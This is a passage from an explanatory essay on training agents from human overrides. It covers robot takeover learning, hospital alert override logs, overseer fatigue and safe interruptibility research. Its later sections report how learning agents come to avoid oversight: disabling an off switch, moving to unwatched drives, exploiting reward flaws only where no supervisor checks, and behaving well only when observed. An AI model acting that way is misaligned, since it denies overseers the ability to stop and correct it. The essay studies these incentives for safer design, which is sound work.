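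The same sessions showed when people step in. One might expect a takeover to follow an especially bad action, but the robot's actions were about as good at moments of takeover as at other times. What differed was the robot's recent progress, which had stalled or gone backwards. Teegavarapu and colleagues wrote this as a rule that predicts a takeover when

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state, $k$ is a window of nine steps and $\delta$ is a threshold fitted to the data. On sessions held back for testing, the rule caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, and 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on the quality of the latest action caught 45%, with 11% of its predictions right, and random guessing scored 8% on both. None of these predicts people well. Still, the result counts against methods such as RLIF, which penalises only the step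 just before a takeover. An overseer who stops the storage agent at its fortieth folder may have no complaint about that folder and may simply have lost patience with the last ten.

### Learning from corrections of mixed quality

Q-OIL, the method the paper is named after, uses human corrections as hints about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus $b$ on top of the task's own reward. If this were done carelessly, it would backfire, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps. Part of the bonus would be credited to the mistake that led the human to take over, and the robot would learn to repeat such mistakes.

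Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this by keeping two estimates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\\
Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{person in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')
\end{aligned}
$$

The policy is trained to maximize $Q_{\text{bonus}}$, but that estimate uses $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus, to value future steps. The fumble therefore gains nothing, whereas a single estimate would credit it with an extra 0.09 when $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus appears in less of the training data, and the task's own reward increasingly determines what the policy learns. The policy is also trained to imitate the corrections, with a small weight of 0.1.

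Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs, and Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, learned something but did less well. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. Luo and colleagues had found that RLIF did much better than the DAgger family, but their simulated overseers reacted to single bad actions. The step limit may explain part of the reversal, since methods that learn from reward tend to need more data than those that copy. Even so, the reversal is a reason for caution about results from simulated overseers. HG-DAgger was competitive when Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated an overseer who never failed.

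After 17 takeovers, a real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials. The strongest rival method needed 36 takeovers and never completed the task.

*ROVE* (2026), from the robot maker XPENG and three universities, studies humanoid robots, which even skilled operators take over badly. The operator wears a headset and a motion-capture rig, and has to match their pose to the robot's before they can do anything useful. They often begin by hesitating or pulling a hand back. ROVE calls this phase "adaptation" and separates it from the recovery that follows.

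The separation matters because of how rewards are assigned. The learner loses 1 point for each step, none for a successful finish, and 500 for a failure. When a person takes over, the learner applies the 500-point penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. It therefore treats both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling as leading to failure, and only the recovery as leading to success.

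ROVE then estimates the value of each state in a way that favours the better recorded outcomes. Suppose half the recorded runs from a state went on to score −20 points and half scored −100. The average is −60. With an illustrative weight of 0.9 on outcomes above the estimate and 0.1 on those below, the estimate is $0.9 \times (-20) + 0.1 \times (-100) = -28$, which is closer to what a competent recovery would achieve. ROVE marks the 30% of actions that most improve on their state's value as good and the rest as bad, so a clumsy correction stays in the data as an example of what to avoid. It trains the policy on both kinds with the marks attached, and steers the robot towards good actions when the robot works alone.

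In ROVE's tests, a robot that copied every correction picked up the operators' hesitation. It did worse at both wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster than a robot trained only on demonstrations. With ROVE's own method, success rose over three rounds from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (9 to 16 of 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task (17 to 26 of 30).

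Both methods can discount a bad correction because they also use evidence of whether the robot finished the task. The storage agent's engineers would find such evidence harder to get. It is easy to check whether the robot's bottle is in the pocket, but nobody knows whether deleting a folder was a mistake until someone looks for it.

### Redesigning a system from its override records

People can also read the record of overrides and change the system themselves, without the agent learning anything. The clearest measurement comes from warehouses run by the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Workers sometimes did this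 because they knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution, and sometimes because they could not, or would not, carry out a fiddly arrangement exactly as prescribed.

The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and had a new algorithm adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages predicted to be moved, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes cost more in cardboard. According to a university news article, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), the time saved outweighs that cost, and Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year.

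This is strong evidence because the assignment was random and Sun and colleagues measured packing time. The fall in overrides alone would have proved little, because workers could never switch to a larger box if the algorithm always prescribed the largest one.

Hospitals keep override records on a far larger scale. Their record systems show alerts, for example when a doctor orders a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. Staff can dismiss an alert and carry on, which hospitals call an override. This is only loosely comparable to stopping a deletion, because the alert only advises, but in both cases someone has to work out from a log of rejections whether the system or the person was wrong.

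Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, got the idea of using these records by accident. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* recounts that some of the comments staff had typed stood out to a student researcher reviewing overrides, which led to five malfunctioning alerts being found. Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then tested whether such comments could identify broken rules systematically. The number of comments on a rule did not predict whether it was broken, but strongly negative comments did. Extract Systems' *identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a software vendor's account of the study, reports that of 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were fine. Sorting the rules by number of comments was worse than random order at putting the broken ones first.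 A trained text classifier did best, and a simpler check for angry comments also did well with less work. Partners went on to review the comments every day.

That approach depends on staff recording why they overrode an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi Arabian hospitals, where staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

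Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, did not use comments. They took two years of alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2,991,823 in total, of which staff had accepted 12.3%. They trained a machine learning model to predict whether somebody would accept a given alert, using 2,689 facts about the patient, the staff member and the setting. They then extracted if-then rules from the model and turned them into 1,727 candidate suggestions, such as not showing a breast cancer screening alert for patients in a hospice.

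They judged 96 of the suggestions helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made on its own, and clinicians approved the other 20 in interviews. Together the 96 would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3%. Two alerts, one about confirming that a patient is in bed and one about unfinished medication lists, account for 92% of that reduction.

The rejected suggestions are just as instructive:

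| Alert | Where staff tended to reject it | What reviewers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Certain painkillers in pregnancy | On the ward for women who had already given birth | Exclude the ward (the hospital had already done so) |
| Advice on a first dose of warfarin | At visits to the blood-thinner clinic | Exclude these visits, since few of the patients are new to the drug |
| Naloxone for patients at risk of an opioid overdose | At prescription refills | Keep the alert because of a state law |
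| Missing weight for a child | At a hospital mainly for adults | Keep the alert, and consider training the staff |
| Suicidal thoughts | Among staff logged on under one psychiatric department | Keep the alert, and consider training the staff |

In the last two rows, the overrides were the problem. A system that adjusted itself to fit them would have improved its override rate by no longer warning some staff about suicidal patients. Vanderbilt's reviewers could see this because the suggestions were in plain language and nothing changed until a person agreed. The method also found changes that people had missed or made late. The hospital had made 62% of the helpful changes by 2021 and another 16% after 2022, but its reviewers had never identified the remaining 22%. However, the study was retrospective, so nobody knows how the changes would have affected patients.

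A later study from the Mayo Clinic, another American hospital system, shows that overrides can also surge while an alert's logic stays the same. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff and found that 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, which warns that a patient isn't under the right isolation precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no logical error in the alert and no change to it. But the hospital had stopped requiring everybody to wear masks around that time, and interviews suggested that this was one of the causes.

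### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the storage company's override rate falls from 20% of jobs to 8%. The rate depends on the share of jobs that are harmful ($h$), the share of harmful jobs the overseer stops ($d$), and the share of harmless jobs the overseer stops by mistake ($f$).

$$\text{override rate} = d\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

The alert overseer from earlier has $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, and the original agent has $h = 0.2$, so the override rate is 20%. If that overseer tires and catches only 20% of the harm, the override rate falls to $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. It also falls to 8% if the overseer stays alert and the agent improves until only 4% of its jobs are harmful, since $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.96 = 0.08$.

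| In 1,000 jobs | Alert overseer, original agent | Tired overseer, original agent | Alert overseer, improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Harmful jobs stopped | 160 | 40 | 32 |
| Harmless jobs stopped | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Override rate | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Harmful share of the stopped jobs | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Harmful jobs that went ahead | 40 | 160 | 8 |
| Harmful share of the jobs that went ahead | 5% | 17.4% | 0.9% |

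The override rate was the same in both cases, but the company did 20 times as much damage in one as in the other. Examining the overrides more closely would not help much either, because half of the tired overseer's stops were justified, against 40% for the alert overseer with the better agent. A manager who reviewed only the stopped jobs might well conclude that the tired overseer was the better one.

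A small audit of the jobs that nobody stopped is enough to tell a tired overseer from an improved agent. A random check of 50 of these 920 jobs should find about nine harmful ones if the overseer is tired, and most likely none if the agent has improved. A company that suspects its overseer whenever the auditor finds three or more would mistake one case for the other no more than about 1% of the time. The auditor must be able to recognise harm, which for a deletion may mean asking the folder's owner or keeping backups long enough to see who complains.

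An agent that keeps learning has the same difficulty as the manager. If it still assumes an alert overseer, it takes silence to mean a 5% chance of harm when the true figure is 17%, and so becomes more confident in deletions that nobody really checked. (Agents that lower the rate by learning to avoid overrides are a further possibility, and the next section takes them up.)

### Tired overseers and practised ones

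Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They say that people who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Over a longer period, people who hand over the work itself lose the skill to judge it. The argument draws on automation research going back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when the machine fails.

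Worse, if a developer counts approvals as successes in training, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired overseers let through, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next overseer's attention slip sooner.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reviews other people's findings, and there is still little evidence on AI agents in particular. Much of the evidence comes from aviation-style monitoring, office use of chatbots or developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can judge a search result at leisure, but has to follow an agent's plan while the agent is carrying it out. They seem right about the difficulty, but their reply doesn't show how fast people actually decline.

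They suggest watching for overseers who disagree with the agent less and less often, as a sign of growing acquiescence. By the arithmetic above, a better agent would produce the same decline. Two of their other proposals would distinguish these explanations. One is the audit, and the other is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. Planting errors measures $d$ directly. Of 20 planted bad deletions, the alert overseer should stop about 16 and the tired one about 4. (The planted deletions must be harmless if they get through.) Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use for other purposes, and that people may start adjusting their work to score well on the measure.

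Usage data show how hard such patterns are to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted almost twice as often, so their greater use of automatic approval isn't clear evidence of fatigue or complacency. Anthropic's explanation is that they move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who don't review each action beforehand also have more to interrupt, and those who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may have been different from the start.

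In the same report, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Because the success rate rose, it is reasonable to attribute at least part of the drop in interventions to improvement in the agent.

### Testing whether an override helped

Even an alert overseer may override the AI without improving the result. The job might have gone well anyway, or the correction might have spoiled it. One way to check whether an override helped is to rerun the job from the same point with and without it.

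Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test on this principle. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, recalled products and booked damaged stock. The researchers could restore the shop exactly to its state before any step $t$. They then put a replacement action $a'$ in place of the agent's own action $a_t$, let the same agent carry on, and recorded whether it succeeded. They did this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The intervention's score was the difference between the two success rates:

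$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes with } a'}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with } a_t}{5}$$

The test used 62 failed runs, chosen because the agents failed them consistently. Even so, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of placebo reruns, which started from a random step with nothing changed. Counting successes after an intervention without this comparison would overstate its effect. The best of 13 language models that proposed a replacement raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably.

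In one run, the agent had worked out a customer's compensation but sent an incomplete email about it. Replacing that email with a complete one raised success from one rerun in five to all five. Another model made its correction one step earlier and changed the amount of a refund, which lowered success from three reruns in five to none.

Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs live, each with one chance to replace an action before it took effect and without knowing how the run would end. Four of these models had also diagnosed the same failures afterwards. Three did about equally well at both tasks. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards but only 30.6 when it had to prevent them. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

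All the interveners here were models, so these figures don't describe people, but the procedure would also work for human overrides. The company could start from a copy of the storage system as it was before the override, let the agent continue five times after the overseer archives the contracts folder and five times after the agent deletes it, and compare the damage. The procedure needs an environment that engineers can restore exactly, which rules out most work that involves other people or physical objects.

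When events can't be rerun, a company can test overrides by blocking some of them and comparing the outcomes. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in a field experiment on the prices of 32,000 products in 12 countries. Staff proposed prices to replace an algorithm's, and the experiment blocked some of them. To limit the business risk, it blocked only proposals already predicted to do badly, so the results can't show how valuable human pricing is in general. A retailer can afford a few wrong prices, but nobody should block an overseer's attempt to stop a deletion just to see what happens, unless the deletion runs on a copy.

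### Whether lessons from single cases carry over

An override that helped with one job may teach the agent nothing about later jobs. Each override covers a single case, and the agent can learn to handle those cases well without learning why its original decisions were wrong.

The most relevant evidence comes from training language models to behave ethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used a test of fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes misbehaved. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Some less direct kinds of training generalised better. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in the fictional ones to about zero, although giving advice is very different from being tempted oneself. Training on documents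 about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

A file of overrides consists of cases similar to the test. If the storage company trains its agent on 160 stopped deletions and then tests it on similar folders, the agent may pass without having learned to ask who still needs a file. The comparison with Kutasov and colleagues' work is loose, since they studied fictional dilemmas rather than corrections by overseers, but it fits LiveAsset's finding that an agent did somewhat worse without the explanations of why users had objected.

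Narrow lessons can also be exactly what a company wants. Vanderbilt's reviewers didn't need a general theory of unwelcome alerts when one ward needed an exclusion, and a rule that protects contracts for ten years is useful even if it protects nothing else. The danger is testing an agent only on cases like those it learned from and then trusting it more widely. Before the storage company lets its retrained agent work on the engineering department's backups, it should test the agent on folders unlike any that an overseer has stopped it from deleting.

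## When learning from overrides teaches an agent to avoid them

An agent can lower its override rate without doing less harm by working where people are unlikely to stop it. An ordinary learning rule can produce this habit because supervised work yields less reward, even if the agent has no plan to escape supervision.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This reduces the average reward for outdoor work to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The person only wanted to get the robot out of the rain, but accidentally taught it to avoid its more important job.

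### Safe interruptibility

A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions teach it neither to prevent them nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong make this precise by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, and not as an event in the world around it. While it learns, the agent follows

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid s) = \theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

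Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is whatever people make it do instead, such as standing still. $I(s)$ is 1 in a state that calls for an interruption, for example because somebody has pressed the stop button, and 0 in a state that doesn't. (The full definition allows values in between.) The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that a call for an interruption takes effect at time $t$. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a schedule on which $\theta_t$ rises to 1 and

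$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] = 0$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, interruptions included. $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following the agent's own policy from then on with no further interruptions, and $V^{*}$ is the value of the best possible policy under the same assumption. In other words, the agent learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. However often people carry such a robot in from the rain, it keeps setting out for the boxes.

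Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, doesn't, but a small change to its update rule fixes that. They also proved that an idealised agent has a weaker version of the property, which holds on average over time. This agent can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent must come to resist its stop button.

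The proof for Q-learning requires strong conditions. The number of states must be finite, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must keep trying every action in every state. The storage agent doesn't meet the second condition, because it can't restore a deleted folder that has no backup.

The schedule for $\theta_t$ also requires the agent to ignore the stop button sometimes. If the overseer stopped every deletion of a contracts folder and the agent always obeyed, it would never see what follows a deletion, and its estimate would never settle. One schedule that works is $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the agent's visits to the state. At the hundredth visit the agent would ignore one stop in ten, and at the ten-thousandth, one in a hundred. Few companies would accept a stop button that the agent sometimes ignores, so in practice the agent would have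 to learn from deletions the overseer happened to miss.

### How three learning rules respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to almost any way of changing an agent's actions. Its model adds one function, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, to the usual description of a learning task. This function gives the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without supervision, it equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's behaviour in one state and intervenes in another.

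They compared three rules. Each starts from the action $A_t$ that actually took effect and the reward $R_t$ that followed, and $N$ counts how often that action has taken effect in that state:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \tfrac{1}{N}\big[R_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\big]\\
\text{Virtual Sarsa:}\quad & Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \tfrac{1}{N}\big[R_t + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A') - Q(S_t,A_t)\big], && A' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid S_{t+1})\\
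\text{Empirical Sarsa:}\quad & Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \tfrac{1}{N}\big[R_t + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t,A_t)\big], && A_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}_A(\cdot\mid \pi, S_{t+1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The rules differ only in which next action they use to value the next state. Q-learning uses the best available action, virtual Sarsa draws one from the agent's own policy, and empirical Sarsa uses the one that takes effect after any override.

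Suppose the storage agent first opens one of two drives and then chooses whether to delete a folder there. Deleting a folder earns 2 points on the legal drive, where folders are large, and 1 point on the photo drive. Leaving a folder alone earns nothing. The overseer watches only the legal drive and overrides three out of four deletions there, so that the agent leaves those folders alone.

All three rules assign the same values to actions on the folders themselves. One deletion in four on the legal drive goes through and earns 2 points, so deleting there gets a value of 2. When the overseer steps in, the action that takes effect is leaving the folder alone, so the zero is credited to that action and the value of deleting doesn't change.

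The three rules disagree about which drive to open. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning assigns opening the legal drive a value of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Virtual Sarsa gives the same value once the agent's own policy has settled on deleting. Neither calculation accounts for the overseer stepping in three times out of four. Empirical Sarsa does account for it, which lowers the value to $0.9 \times (0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0) = 0.45$. Opening the photo drive is worth 0.9 under all three rules, so an agent trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa opens the legal drive, and one trained with empirical Sarsa opens the photo drive. But the empirical Sarsa agent has not learned to avoid deleting contracts. If someone put it on the legal drive, it would try to delete them at once.

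All this depends on which action the agent records. In the first Q-learning example, where a stop made deletion look slightly worse, the agent attributed the missing point to the action it had chosen. An agent that keeps records this way treats the overseer as part of the environment, so it will learn to avoid overrides even if it uses Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without overrides if every action continues to take effect from time to time in every state. Virtual Sarsa does too if its random exploration also fades away. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, which they don't in some tasks.

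### Two ways of avoiding an override

An agent can avoid overrides by moving to states where they are rarer. It might hide from its supervisor, disable an off switch or, like the agent above, pick the unwatched drive. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn such behaviour an adversarial state incentive. An agent can also change what it does in its current state, or how its policy looks to an inspector, so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. They call a tendency to learn this an adversarial policy incentive. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, because it takes overrides into account when it values future states but not when it picks its current action. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither incentive.

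Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task in which the agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

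| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

(The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of landing in the other place.)

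Q-learning assigns exploitation in reality a value of 3, the reward on the rare occasions when the supervisor allowed it. It therefore estimates the return from choosing reality as $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, and keeps that estimate even though the supervisor aborts nearly every attempt. Empirical Sarsa learns that reality ends in an abort and estimates the return there as $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$, so it chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes. It doesn't account for the higher rewards in reality that good behavior in the simulation would make possible, because that would require a policy incentive.

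Each rule learned the policy shown in the table in all 100 of its runs, which were ten million steps long. All three happened to start with the policy the supervisor wanted, because of how the program broke ties, but they moved away from it even though their rewards fell. Direct reward maximisation, which compares whole policies by the total reward they earn, has both incentives, and it learned to behave well only where the supervisor was checking.

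Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are probably preferable here, even though they score worst, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. A storage agent that keeps trying to delete contracts in front of the overseer is annoying, but its attempts provide evidence about what to fix, which the overseer would not get from an agent that had moved to the photo drive.

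In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a problem with part of this analysis. Langlois and Everitt infer the two incentives from causal diagrams, which are reliable only if each part of the system keeps working the same way when other parts change. An overseer who changes their habits in response to the agent's policy would break that assumption. The objection doesn't affect the convergence proofs, which don't use the diagrams.

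### Off switches and whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already tested two learning agents in small grid worlds. In the off-switch test, an agent has to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, it is interrupted and stays stuck until the run ends. A button on a slightly longer route disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, ignored it, but only after the researchers had changed the program to learn from the move that took effect instead of the one the agent had proposed. The same choice of which move to record determines what the storage agent learns.

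In the second test, the agent can damage itself. It is heading for a gold coin worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking the whisky makes 90% of its later moves random, so it takes far longer to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update rule walked around it.

Leike and colleagues put this down to the difference between on-policy rules such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy rules such as Q-learning, which can learn the value of a better one. Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests, with a smaller grid for the whisky, and showed that this isn't the dividing line:

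| Rule | On-policy? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Yes | No |

What counts is whether the rule values the future by the actions the agent would choose or by those that take effect. (Virtual Sarsa's result with the off switch is less solid than the table suggests, as individual runs wavered between strategies.)

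No rule in the table passes both tests. Q-learning values every state as though the agent's chosen actions will take effect there. This is why the agent leaves the switch alone, but also why it drinks the whisky, since the value of drinking is calculated as though the agent will then walk straight to the coin. A storage agent of this kind might install a fast new deletion tool that deletes the wrong folder nine times in ten.

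A designer can get round this by choosing which action to record. If the program records the action that took effect for human overrides, but the action the agent chose for failures of its own equipment, the overrides won't affect what Q-learning learns, and the agent will still learn to avoid the damage. This requires telling overrides from equipment failures, so a log of who was in control at each step would be useful here too. The remedy works only if the change to the agent's action depends only on the current state and what the policy does there, which isn't true of a supervisor who aborts the agent in reality for what it would do in simulation.

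Ignoring interruptions has other drawbacks. Orseau and Armstrong point out that if people switch a robot off every night at 2 a.m., it ought to prepare for that. A storage agent that ignores interruptions would instead start moving a huge archive at 1:59. Kenton and colleagues note more generally that it is suboptimal for an agent to ignore what it knows about overrides. Safe interruptibility therefore means deliberately making an agent ignore useful information, so a developer who selects agents purely for the reward they earn will tend to select against it.

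### Learning from overrides while ignoring them

After a thousand stops, the Q-learning storage agent still values deleting contracts at 2 points. It will never resist its overseer, but it will never improve either. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the requirement by saying that after an interruption, the agent should update as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The bracketed term in the Q-learning rule would then be zero, so the update would change nothing. This seems to contradict the idea of learning from overrides.

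Part of the contradiction disappears because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. That assumption is reasonable in the rain example, where the person doesn't object to outdoor work, so the robot has nothing to learn from being carried in. But in the contracts folder example, the reward function is wrong because it rewards clearing any folder, whatever it contains. The stop therefore provides information that the rewards do not.

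The usual way to resolve the rest is to have the agent learn that the action was bad without learning how likely an override is. Suppose the company uses its overrides to estimate a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action and subtracts it from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - c(s,a)$$

The agent then learns from $\tilde r$ by Q-learning or virtual Sarsa. If deleting a contracts folder carries a penalty of 5, the reward for deleting it becomes $2 - 5 = -3$, and the agent leaves the folder alone. It will also prefer the photo drive, since the legal drive has nothing left worth deleting. This behavior looks the same as the empirical Sarsa agent's.

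Moving the overseer to the photo drive distinguishes the two agents. Empirical Sarsa now values opening the photo drive at $0.9 \times 0.25 \times 1 = 0.225$ and the legal drive at 1.8, so that agent returns to the legal drive and deletes the contracts. The agent with the corrected reward function stays with the photo drive. The same change can be used to test whether a learning process meets the condition. If people change how closely they watch but the harm each action does stays the same, the agent's policy should not change.

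The proposal passes this test only if $c$ is right, and $c$ comes from overrides, which happen only where somebody is watching. Suppose there are 100 contracts folders on the legal drive and another 100 on an old archive drive that nobody checks. The overseer stops 75 deletions on the first drive and none on the second. A learner that treats the absence of an override as approval will learn that deleting contracts is harmful on the legal drive and fine in the archive. What it learns then depends on the chance of an override, and no choice of update rule can remove that dependence.

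A better estimate has to allow for the overseer's attention. If they catch three harmful deletions in four, 75 stops suggest that all 100 deletions were harmful. In the unwatched archive, the learner should ignore the silence and carry over what it knows about contracts from the legal drive. So the slogan is slightly wrong. Whoever estimates the cost needs to know how likely an override was. The policy is what must not depend on it. (This puts a lot of weight on the estimate, which the agent may be able to influence.)

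Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to avoid this problem by simply dropping interrupted episodes can introduce a bias of its own. In the legal drive example, if the company discards the 75 deletions that the overseer stopped, the record still contains the 25 that nobody stopped, each apparently a success. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers switching off learning while somebody is pressing the button, then proposes a more elaborate method in which the agent continues in a simulation where it still seems to be earning reward, and so never notices the interruption.

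### Takeovers as penalties

Several of the robot methods described earlier do something much simpler and penalise the agent for being overridden. Safe interruptibility gives no protection here, because a learning rule that ignores changes to the agent's actions still responds to changes in its rewards. In another test by Leike and colleagues, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when a supervisor is present, but nothing when the supervisor is away. The supervisor is present in half the runs, and the agent can see whether this is one of them. Both agents learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away, including Rainbow, which had left the off switch alone.

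RLIF, which scores each takeover as −1, fails the condition by design. Its average reward for an action is $-\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the probability that the person intervenes, so the agent learns only about the chance of an override. How well it works therefore depends on when people step in. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, when simulated overseers stepped in at random, RLIF's average score fell from 78 to 35 on a task of turning a pen in a robot hand, and from 104 to 67 on a walking task.

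Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out what happens between these extremes. They consider the set $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ of all behaviours that keep interventions to a minimum, and measure how much the overseer's choices reveal about the task by the spread in true reward within it:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^* \rangle$$

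Here $d$ and $d'$ record how often two policies visit each state-action pair, and $r^*$ is the true reward function, which the learner never sees. If the overseer stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy is left in the set and the spread is zero. If the overseer stops only one bad action, many policies remain and some of them are useless. The storage agent could avoid every override by leaving contracts alone, never opening the legal drive, or doing nothing.

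RLIF chooses badly among behaviors that avoid interventions. Pronovost and colleagues showed that, once it has ruled out interventions, it selects only for variety in its actions. In one of their experiments, an overseer stopped a simulated lander from descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by staying away from the ground altogether.

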